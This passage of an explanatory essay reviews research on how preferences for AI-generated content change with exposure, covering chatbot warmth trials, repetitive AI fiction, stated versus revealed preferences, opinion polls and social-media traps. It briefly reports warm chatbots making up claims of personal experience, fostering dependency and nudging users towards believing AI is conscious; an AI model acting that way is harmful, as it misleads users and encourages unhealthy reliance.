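If the lead kept shrinking by 0.36 points a session, it would reach zero near session 31, early in the seventh week. This is an extrapolation, since nobody rated a session after the 20th. If the lead instead shrank by the same proportion each session, it would still be about 1.6 points after another 19 sessions and would never reach zero.

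Averaged over the month, the warm versions were 7.4 points more engaging. A company that went by the first session would have correctly identified them as more engaging, but would have overestimated their lead by about half. People also preferred moderate warmth to the highest level. They found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, with no sign of that changing over the month, so first impressions of helpfulness lasted better than first impressions of engagement.

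Conversation topic is a clearer case of a first preference that didn't last. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated UK policy. In the first session the emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging, but that lead shrank by 0.22 points a session. On a linear trend, it was gone by about session 13, and the policy debates were 1.6 points ahead by session 20. Measuring engagement only on the first day would have given the wrong answer about which topic was more engaging at the end of the month.

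Each participant used only one version, so the results are ratings, not choices between a warm chatbot and a cold one. The trial is good evidence that early enthusiasm for a chatbot's manner can fade, but it tested conversation, not stories or pictures. Because both versions were AI, it also can't show how long a preference for an AI poem over a human one would last.

### Liking it less but wanting it more

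Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to have more. People can want something without liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, mostly because it jumped in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

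The researchers then worked out whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit a pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes users of all five versions, even the coldest, and counts every upward or downward trend, however slight. Liking fell for 41.1% of people and wanting rose for 68.2%. If these changes were independent, we would expect about 28% of people (0.411 × 0.682) to show both, which is somewhat more than the 23.0% observed.

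The random assignment is better evidence of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. The difference was one in 11 between people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and people who debated policy with a cold one.

Another 1,506 people had a single session and then no more contact with the chatbot for a month. At the end of each study, participants could say goodbye to the AI before it shut down, which took time and earned them nothing extra. After the month of conversations, 44% of participants said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had just had their only session. Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people to the long or short study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But they did randomly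 assign versions of the chatbot within the long study, and the warm ones raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points out of 100. In the short study, warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

A month with a warm version made people no healthier emotionally or socially than a month with a cold one. The estimate for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction, although a few people could still have gained or lost a lot.

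### A month with ChatGPT

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether using AI changes whom people want to talk to. In a study with OpenAI, they asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some got personal topics, some got non-personal ones, and some could discuss anything. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

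Overall, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift depended on what people had talked about:

| Topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group hardly changed, so a month of general ChatGPT use probably wasn't enough to cause the shift. People had to use it for something close to the purpose in question.

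However, the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The groups also differed before the first conversation, when 31.6% of the personal group but only 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI. If the groups were of similar size, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. One explanation is that people who disliked telling a chatbot about their problems dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but that can't correct for the loss of people who left for this reason. The study also didn't check whether people's stated choices matched whom they turned to when they next had a problem.

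Shorter experiments by the same team have less of this imbalance. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other and told them which it was. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who got the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who got the stranger.

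People had evidently learned from the experience. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI found it about as supportive as people who had wanted the AI had expected. Those who had wanted a human and got one found that person less supportive than they had hoped. The human was a stranger, another participant who had been asked to be kind, so these results don't show how an AI compares with a friend.

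First preferences also affected the experience. People rated the AI clearly above the stranger only if they had initially chosen the AI. Still, another AI model scored its replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted it. A trial that assigns everyone to AI will therefore include people who enjoy it less because they didn't choose it.

### Why a later preference isn't automatically truer

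If people want something different after a month than they did on the first day, the reason for the change determines whether the later preference is their real one and the first was a mistake.

| Process | What changes | Is the later preference a better guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | What the person knows about the option | Usually, if what they learned is true |
| Habituation | How strongly they respond to it for now | For daily use, but not for occasional use |
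| Dependence | How much they want it, without liking it more | Usually not |
| Changed taste | What they enjoy | The change alone doesn't settle it |

When a reader discovers that an AI novelist never resolves a plot, their later view of its books deserves more weight than their first because they have learned something about the books. A reader who has had ten of its thrillers in two weeks may just need a rest. Their boredom is a good reason to cancel a subscription, but they shouldn't advise a friend against reading one of the thrillers because of it. Someone who keeps opening a story app they no longer enjoy may be dependent on it. A viewer who comes to prefer short videos to long films has changed their taste, which isn't necessarily an error.

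Exposure can also give people false beliefs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm version of the AI moved people 4.9 points out of 100 towards believing that AI is actually conscious, while a single session didn't. If that belief is false, people's views became less accurate with more exposure.

More than one of these processes could explain each study's results. People may have tired of the warm chatbot's jokes and could enjoy them again after a few weeks away, or they may have realised that its claims of personal experience were made up, which a break wouldn't change. The rise in the share of people who would take a personal problem to ChatGPT could come from learning, dependence or a new taste, all of which would produce the same survey answer.

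### What a single pair can't show

Someone who compares one AI story with one human story can't tell whether the AI's next fifty stories will be much the same. If they are, readers could prefer the AI's story in every blind comparison and still tire of its stories.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, and about half contained a lighthouse. A character called Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, and the name was about 900 times as common as in contemporary published novels. More than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

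In a blind comparison, a lighthouse in one story is just a setting, and perhaps a good one. But if each story has a 51.2% chance of containing a lighthouse, someone who reads ten stories will find lighthouses in about five of them on average, and has a 99% chance of finding them in at least two.

Training turned a rare pattern into a dominant one, so the models didn't get this habit by copying what was most common in their data. In the public training data of OLMo, one of the four models, fewer than 4% of the stories across the later stages contain any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples the model first learned to imitate, 8.0% in the data for learning from preferences, and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models are steered away from copyrighted characters and adult content towards whatever seems safest, but they haven't tested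 this.

These figures are probably close to the worst case, because the requests gave the models no material to build on and the models were small and cheap. D K and Hatzel (2026) ran a fairer test in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They took 44 story ideas from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with short stories that people had written for each, and gave the same ideas to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They then compared the stories in threes to find which of two was closer in narrative to the third.

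Human judges chose the closer story in 100 sets of three, and an automated method that agreed with them 82% of the time did the same for thousands more. For most models, a second story by the same model was closer 80–90% of the time. For human writers, a story by another human was closer only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

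D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like the average human story. If each story is a point on a map, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen points is twice the average squared distance from a point to the centre, so a story at the centre resembles most of the others more closely than they resemble one another. Such a story might please a wide range of readers once, but reading many of them would be dull. Asking the models to avoid the obvious, or making their choice of words more random, did little to help.

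AI help seems to have a similar effect on human writers. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI assistance made individual stories better but the group of stories less diverse. Someone comparing single stories would see only the improvement.

Some kinds of repetition are easy to fix. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

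Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. If ten characters include three called Elias, two called Mara and five with unique names, the chance is (3×2 + 2×1)/(10×9) ≈ 9%. The average for the models was 7.3%. Giving them a list of banned names didn't solve the problem, because they overused other names instead. The figure fell to 0.4% when the model wrote each story with blanks for the names and suggested several sets of names to fill them, and a program then chose among the sets, favouring names it hadn't used much before.

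No comparable fix exists for plots, which probably matter more to readers. But none of these researchers measured boredom. Someone who reads an AI story once a month may never notice how often lighthouses appear, and someone who writes detailed requests may see fewer of them.

### How a small lead can wear off

Suppose that a reader enjoys their first AI story 0.3 points more than a typical human one, on a seven-point scale. Each further AI story resembles the earlier ones, so the reader enjoys it 0.05 points less than the one before. Human stories stay as enjoyable as ever. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a real preference can stop being useful. The AI's lead on the nth story is

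0.3 − 0.05 × (n − 1)

| Story | AI's lead on this story | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4th | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 7th | 0 | 1.05 |
| 10th | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| 13th | −0.30 | 0 |

The lead is gone at the seventh story. By the thirteenth, the reader has lost everything they gained from the first six and would have been equally happy reading human stories all along. If the lead starts at *a* and shrinks by *d* with each story, it reaches zero at story 1 + *a*/*d*, and the total gain reaches zero at story 1 + 2*a*/*d*.

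A blind comparison of first stories would correctly measure the AI story's 0.3-point lead, and it would be the right guide for someone who wants one story. But someone who relied on it to sign up for twenty AI stories would end up 3.5 points worse off. A reader who can switch does best, because they can read six AI stories, gain 1.05 points and then go back to human ones. Fading appeal therefore does the most harm when people commit in advance or when an app chooses what comes next.

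The example favors human writers too much by assuming that readers never tire of their stories. If readers tire of both human and AI stories, the difference between the two rates is what matters. Readers would also tire more slowly of a more varied AI. If enjoyment fell by only 0.02 points with each story, the AI's lead would last until the sixteenth story.

### When familiarity helps

Repetition can also make people like something more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, and found that they tended to prefer the ones they had seen more often. A 2017 review by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that in such experiments, liking typically rises with repetition at first and later falls. That early rise may explain why people came to like the cold chatbots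 more over four weeks. If AI prose seems odd to readers at first, they might also come to like it more as it becomes familiar, and early comparisons would then underrate it. But Zajonc's participants saw the same items again, which isn't quite the same as reading new stories that resemble earlier ones.

Some people seek repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024 between a free chatbot and users who had agreed to share them. About a third of the conversations involved fiction. Among people who had asked for fiction at least twice, an average of 42% of requests were repeats or near-repeats, and among the heaviest users the figure was 69%. The most prolific user started almost the same piece of fan fiction, in which a character unexpectedly goes into labour, thousands of times over several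 months.

Gupta and colleagues argue that many of these people enjoyed seeing the same story turn out differently each time. People also return repeatedly to the same human-made work. The paper mentions an audiobook listener who played Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy over and over for more than five hours a day.

This is good evidence against the idea that everyone wants variety, but it doesn't show that repetition is generally pleasant. Nobody asked these users whether they were satisfied, and some may have repeated a request because the last story was bad. More than 80% of the fiction conversations came from 2% of the fiction users, and anyone who got bored could leave and stop contributing data. The users also chose what to repeat. Someone who requests the same premise every night may still be annoyed when a detail they didn't request, such as a lighthouse, keeps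 appearing.

The taste tests that favoured New Coke are a popular example of a first preference that didn't last. In *Blink* (2005), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argues that a sip test favours the sweeter drink, which may become cloying over a whole can. He cites Carol Dollard, who had developed new products at Pepsi and often seen people prefer one drink in a sip test and another after drinking it at home. Readers could similarly prefer an AI paragraph full of striking images at first, but tire of it sooner than a plainer one. But New Coke is weak evidence about how quickly people tire of sweetness, because customers who wanted the drink they had grown up with would have protested even if the new one had never become cloying.

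### Thirty pages, and whole books

The closest thing to a long reading test compares translations. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 avid readers. Each read the openings of two recent foreign novels, about 30 pages apiece, in full in both the published human translation and an AI translation, without knowing which was which. After at least a day's break, they compared the two versions again in chunks of about 300 words.

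After reading the full openings, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%), which could be chance. In the short chunks they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68%), which is unlikely to be chance. The two percentages are close, so the results give no sign that long reading and short comparisons lead to different answers. However, the sample is too small to rule out a fairly large difference, and the readers already knew both versions when they saw the chunks.

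However, the AI translation varied more in quality within a book than the human translation did, so a researcher who relied on a single excerpt and happened to pick a good one would have overrated it. The experiment also can't show whether an AI can write a novel that holds a reader's interest for 300 pages, because human novelists wrote the plots and characters.

No controlled experiment appears to have compared complete AI novels with complete human ones. The imitation study by Chakrabarty and colleagues used only short excerpts. Co-author Paramveer Dhillon told the University of Michigan School of Information in January 2026 that keeping plot, characters and pacing consistent over a whole book was the bigger challenge, and that the team was studying it next. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) generated books averaging 49,000 words but mostly asked readers about five sampled passages from each.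 The readers' ratings agreed only a little better than chance (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of following such long texts.

*AutoFiction* describes an online platform that hosts 41 AI-written books and collects reviews, comments on individual paragraphs and reading times. Early readers had mixed reactions, and some praised the descriptions and ideas. Reading times could eventually show where people give up, but without similar figures for human-written novels, they can't show whether people give up sooner on AI-written ones.

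The broadest evidence on whole books comes from sales. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used detection software on 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Novels that appeared to be more than a quarter AI-written made up a large share of the catalogue but a smaller share of sales, although some sold in commercial quantities. None of the books had a disclosure about AI text, so most buyers couldn't have been acting on a preference for or against it. Sales figures also don't distinguish novels that buyers finished from those they abandoned. Data on how many of these buyers went on to buy the same author's next book would be more informative.

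## How far can people's own statements be trusted?

People are fairly good at saying what they value in general and what annoyed them about a particular piece, but much worse at saying what made them choose one piece over another. Three studies from 2026 measured gaps of this kind and found them real but mostly modest. People can also state wishes that they can't express by choosing between two stories, such as how much of the world's music should come from machines.

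### Putting a taste into words

A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover, because they didn't think to rule that out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) use a case like this to explain how hard it is to state a preference completely. They tested whether an AI serves people better with their written instructions or with a record of their past choices.

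The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could look back at these choices while writing instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The AI's picks could determine their bonuses, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Ellis and Huang gave the instructions to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the choices to another, and had each copy predict what the person would pick from 13 new pairs.

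| What the AI knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

Past choices did better than written instructions by 3 percentage points, or about 0.4 of a question out of 13. The instructions still provided two thirds of the improvement over having no information. But they weren't worth the thought it took to write them, because two past choices did just as well, as long as those choices didn't come from the easiest questions.

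The third row suggests that people's instructions fell short because most people didn't find the right words, even though words can convey nearly all the information in the choices. They wrote 239 characters on average, compared with the AI's 1,546, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where the AI wrote about "expected value".

Some tastes are also harder to describe than others. Someone might take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so in standard theory the person should choose the same way both times. Instructions worked about as well as choices for participants who showed no reversals of this kind, but the advantage of choices was about 6 points larger for those who showed four. Tastes in prose probably have more exceptions than tastes in lotteries, so readers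 may find them even harder to describe.

People also didn't know how good their own instructions were. Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants decided which copy of the AI should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better copy, which could be due to chance.

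The experiment is biased by design against statements because it scores both methods by how well they predict later choices. If a participant wrote "avoid big gambles, I always regret them" and then gambled, the instruction would count as wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for instance because of present bias. This seems a minor problem for small lotteries but would be serious for a reader who plans to read a book and then opens a feed.

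### Abstract questions

Surveys often ask about broad qualities, such as whether people want AI answers to be factual or creative, but people react to a specific text, including its length and layout. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of specific answers, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM's 1,396 participants rated how much each of seven qualities mattered to them in an AI's answers. They then wrote messages to AI models, saw up to four models' answers to each opening message, and scored every answer from 1 to 100.

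On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and factual accuracy at 89. They rated the importance of an answer reflecting their own values at only 54. The survey didn't ask about length, but length was more strongly associated with the answers' scores than any of the other 11 text features that Chen and colleagues measured. Other things being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Answers with more refusals or disclaimers scored lower.

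This doesn't mean that participants were wrong about wanting facts, since they tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their scores depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the number of figures and names as a sign of factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded the matching feature any more than others did (0.09 points, which could be chance). The researchers then used other participants' opinions of which models were factual, creative and so on. On this measure, people who gave a quality one standard deviation more priority rewarded models that were strong on it by an extra 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. The stated priorities were therefore informative,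 but a crude measure of "creative" or "factual" could have made them seem uninformative.

Participants' specific requests were a better guide to how much they cared about length than their priorities among the seven qualities, which didn't predict it. Some participants wrote after a conversation that the answers should be shorter or longer, and those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. But the requests barely helped to predict which of two answers a person would score higher. They raised accuracy from 65.8% by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like on average raised it by 1.11. The data on each person was limited to about six conversations.

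The scores in PRISM are also statements, since nobody paid for an answer or faced any consequences from it. The analysis therefore compares what people say in general with what they say about a particular text. *LiteraryTaste*, a 2025 study that Chen and colleagues cite, used material closer to fiction. Its 60 readers described their reading preferences and then chose the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs of creative texts. Their descriptions were of limited use for modelling their choices.

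### Not knowing what influenced a choice

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their judgements, they often rely on a plausible theory of what should have influenced them.

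The PRISM participants' explanations fit this account. The reasons they gave for choosing an answer closely matched the qualities they saw in it, but had little to do with measured features such as length. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be reporting their impression honestly without knowing that the answer's length helped create it. Similarly, a reader's statement that a story "felt human" is good evidence of how it felt to them, but weak evidence of what made it feel that way.

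In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem among people reading AI summaries of product reviews. They asked 278 adults to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read Amazon's description, then four customer reviews and an AI summary of what customers say, in either order. After each step, they used five-point scales to rate the product and their likelihood of buying it. The researchers chose positive or negative reviews and edited the summaries to be positive or negative too, so the two sometimes disagreed.

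In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

That is plausible, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and it has problems. Suppose a shopper starts at 3, moves to 4 after reading a positive summary, and stays at 4 after reading positive reviews. The method attributes one point of influence to the summary and none to the reviews, although the reviews alone might have moved the shopper to 4. A shopper who ranks the reviews as more helpful isn't necessarily mistaken, especially since "helpful" and "influential" don't mean the same thing.

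The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It says the summary had more influence than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but gives the same figure for cases in which the summary had more influence and the participant ranked the reviews higher. Both figures can be right only if nobody who was influenced more by the summary ranked it higher. That is unlikely, because higher rankings generally went with greater influence, so the size of the gap between rankings and influence is uncertain.

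When the AI summary and the reviews disagreed, participants' ratings moved further towards the reviews, which fits the trust they said they had in human reviewers. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." A summary had much less effect when it came after the reviews than when it came first, but shopping sites and search engines usually put it first, and many people read no further.

### The respectable answer

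Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Ellis and Huang mention it as a reason statements and choices might diverge, but they couldn't test it with their lotteries, because neither option in a pair is more respectable than the other. Choices about AI often do involve a more respectable option. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll by Elon University, 51% of people who use AI chatbots said they felt lazy or felt they were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said that using them sometimes felt like cheating. People who feel this way could easily understate how much they like what the chatbot writes.

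Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people are hiding a preference. They show half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true, not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have enjoyed a story that I knew an AI wrote". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% of people have enjoyed such a story, though no individual has had to admit it. If only 25% say so when asked directly, about 15% of people are hiding it.

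The bias may also go the other way, for instance among people whose employers want them to be enthusiastic about AI. But what people say and what they spend can differ for reasons other than bias. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, people who said they would pay more for human writing bid about the same whichever label they saw. Some may have been giving the respectable answer, but others may have cared about something a bid of a few cents couldn't change, such as whether writers can make a living.

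### Wishes that one purchase can't fulfil

In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 Americans how often they thought they could tell human writing from AI writing. Only 7% said always and 18% usually. By their own account, most people couldn't reliably choose human writing without a label, so when text is unlabeled, asking them is the only way to find out whether they want it.

Concern for artists' incomes is also hard to express through purchases. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties according to each artist's share of all streams. Suppose this pays 0.4 cents a stream. A listener who replaces 100 AI songs with human ones moves 40 cents to human musicians, which is hardly worth the trouble of checking who made each song. If a million listeners did the same, they would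 move $400,000. A listener could therefore vote for a rule that favours human musicians and still play whatever comes on, without contradicting themselves.

Purchases also can't express wishes about culture as a whole. A reader may want most new novels to be written by people, so that there are still novelists in thirty years. But in a bookshop they can only choose between individual books, and their choice won't noticeably affect how many people become novelists.

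### Products people use but wish didn't exist

Social media is the best-studied case of people choosing a product they would rather nobody had. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then asked again after changing what everyone else would do. Participants knew that their answers could lead to real offers.

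| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants on campus were asked to deactivate too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus, themselves included, to deactivate | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows are consistent because they compare different situations. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to users, then using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24, because they would pay $24 for nobody to have it. Giving it up alone would leave them another $55 worse off, at −$79. They are therefore better off using TikTok than being the only one without it, but best off if nobody has it.

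Among users who wanted the platforms gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. People who didn't use TikTok were even keener to be rid of it, and 83% of them would have paid something to make that happen. In the academic version of the work, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the standard measure of consumer benefit is positive for both platforms but turns negative once the harm to non-users is included.

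Bursztyn and colleagues also asked people whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Among users, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, while only 5% of respondents said yes for Maps, an app with no social side. People's answers were strongly correlated with how much they would pay, but the totals differed, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users willing to pay to shut the platform down on their campus. The two measures therefore disagree about which platform is more unwelcome to its users. This may be partly because the question was about the whole world, while the payments were for four weeks at one university.

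Bursztyn and colleagues provide good evidence that people, or at least students, can use a product while wishing it didn't exist. They found this by offering people an option that no app store does. Their main results come from choices with money at stake, so the study isn't evidence for trusting statements over choices in general.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI content. Reading an AI story alone involves little fear of missing out, so the trap is probably weaker there. The trap seems more likely among writers and students, who may use AI because their rivals do. In the Elon poll, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week, and 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, so at least 29% did both (65 + 64 − 100). These people may be in a trap, or they may find chatbots useful now and worry about their future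 effects.

### How the wording changes the answer

Ipsos, Pew Research Center and other pollsters have asked different questions about AI content. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what Americans expect AI to do to the arts, while Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports whether they want to listen to AI music.

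| Survey | What it asked | Main answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Who should create news and entertainment | About three in four said humans | A view of who should do the work |
| Pew Research Center | Whether learning that AI made "a painting you really like" would change how much you like it | 49% less, 48% no change | A predicted reaction to one work |
| Luminate | Whether the use of generative AI makes people more or less interested in music | 44% less, 24% more | Appetite for a kind of product |
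| Annenberg Public Policy Center | "What type of impact" AI will have on "the creative arts" over the next 10 years | 43% negative, 22% positive | A forecast for the whole field |
| Rainie and Anderson | Which of two statements people agree with, that AI will "undermine our sense of purpose" or help us find more | 64% undermine, 36% help | A choice between two forecasts |

The last three polls look very different, with 43%, 44% and 64% giving the negative answer. Much of the difference may come from whether people could give a neutral one. In Annenberg's poll, 24% expected an equal mix of good and bad effects and 10% weren't sure. Without those people, the negative share is

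43 / (43 + 22) ≈ 66%

The same calculation for Luminate gives 65%. The close match with Elon's 64% is partly luck, since the questions cover different subjects, and undecided people might not split the same way if they had to choose. But the calculation shows that leaving out a neutral option can add about 20 points to a headline figure.

A question can also leave out the answer that most people want. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both AI and a human, while 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. If the poll had offered only a human or an AI, it would have missed the majority's preference. Polls that ask whether a human or an AI should write a story may have the same problem, because many readers might prefer a novelist who uses AI for research.

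Wording can reverse the differences between age groups. People over 65 were much less likely than those under 30 to tell Pew that they would like a song less if they learned AI had made it. But in Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), people aged 55 and over were the most negative about engaging with AI-assisted media. Older people may have little interest in AI music but not mind much if a song they already enjoy turns out to be AI-made. A single figure for "young people" would also hide a split. Luminate found that 13- to 17-year-olds were positive on balance about every type of AI-assisted media, while 18- to 24-year-olds were far more negative, by 58 points for films and television with AI-written scripts.

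Provenance seems to matter most to people when they can learn something about a person from it. The most negative reaction in Pew's survey was to a political candidate who had used AI to help write a speech, with 71% saying they would like the candidate less. A speech is supposed to show what the candidate thinks, so whether AI helped write it is relevant to voters. A blind comparison of two speeches could not measure this reaction because it would hide whether AI was used.

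### Which questions to ask

People's statements are most useful for learning what rules they want and whether they care who made something. People know these wishes better than anyone else does, and their views on AI are moderately stable. When Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, their two sets of answers on AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64. Statements are also useful when people make a specific complaint about something they have just read, such as that it was too long.

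People's answers are much less reliable about what caused their choices, how much they would pay, and how they would react to something they haven't experienced. A forecast like the one in Annenberg's poll may accurately reflect what someone expects, but the public has no special knowledge of what the arts will be like in ten years, and someone can expect a change without wanting it.

AI agents that choose for people already have to decide what to do when a person's statements and choices conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models a person's instructions and past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. For lotteries, the choices are probably the better guide. But if a reader has asked an app for no AI-written books and keeps opening AI-written books that aren't labeled, the app should follow the instruction,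 because the reader didn't know what they were choosing.

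## Which measurements come closer to what people want?

Measurements are most informative when people spend time with each option, know what they are choosing between, and then make a choice that requires them to give something up. Nobody appears to have combined all three conditions for AI content, but researchers have tried most of them with search engines, adverts and social media. Beshears and colleagues describe six approaches to estimating normative preferences and recommend using them together: active decisions, asymptotic choice, aggregated choices, reported preferences, informed preferences and structural estimation.

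### Choosing before and after a trial

Requiring an active decision removes the default and makes people say what they want. One firm gave new employees 30 days to say whether they wanted to join its savings plan, and about 95% answered. Enrolment was between the usual opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to opt-out. A streaming service could make every subscriber choose whether to hear AI music. This would overcome inertia, but it wouldn't help people who are wrong about what they would like.

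An experiment on search engines suggests that this is a serious limitation. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, asked one random group of Google users to choose a search engine, and only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% took the offer. When these people then chose again without payment, 33% of them kept Bing. Even if everyone who refused the offer stayed with Google, the share of the whole group that ended up with Bing was

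0.58 × 0.33 ≈ 19%

Most of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. Someone who ticks a box for "no AI stories" may be misjudging AI stories as the Google users misjudged Bing, and so may someone who has been impressed by a single AI story.

Asymptotic choice is what people choose once they have enough experience for their choices to settle. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The early fees were mostly mistakes, so their later behaviour is a better guide to what people want. For AI content, this approach would give more weight to the choices of people who have read dozens of AI stories.

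People who have already read many AI stories are mostly those who liked the first few, so a survey of them would overstate how much everyone else would like AI stories after reading as many. Randomly assigning people to read them solves that problem, but experience can also create dependence, as it may have for some users in the four-week chatbot trial.

People may also keep using something out of neglect. Allcott and colleagues paid a third group to use Bing for two days, then left them to switch back on their own. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted the offer were still using Bing, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. A long trial therefore needs to end with participants making an active choice.

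### Averages, statements and expert opinion

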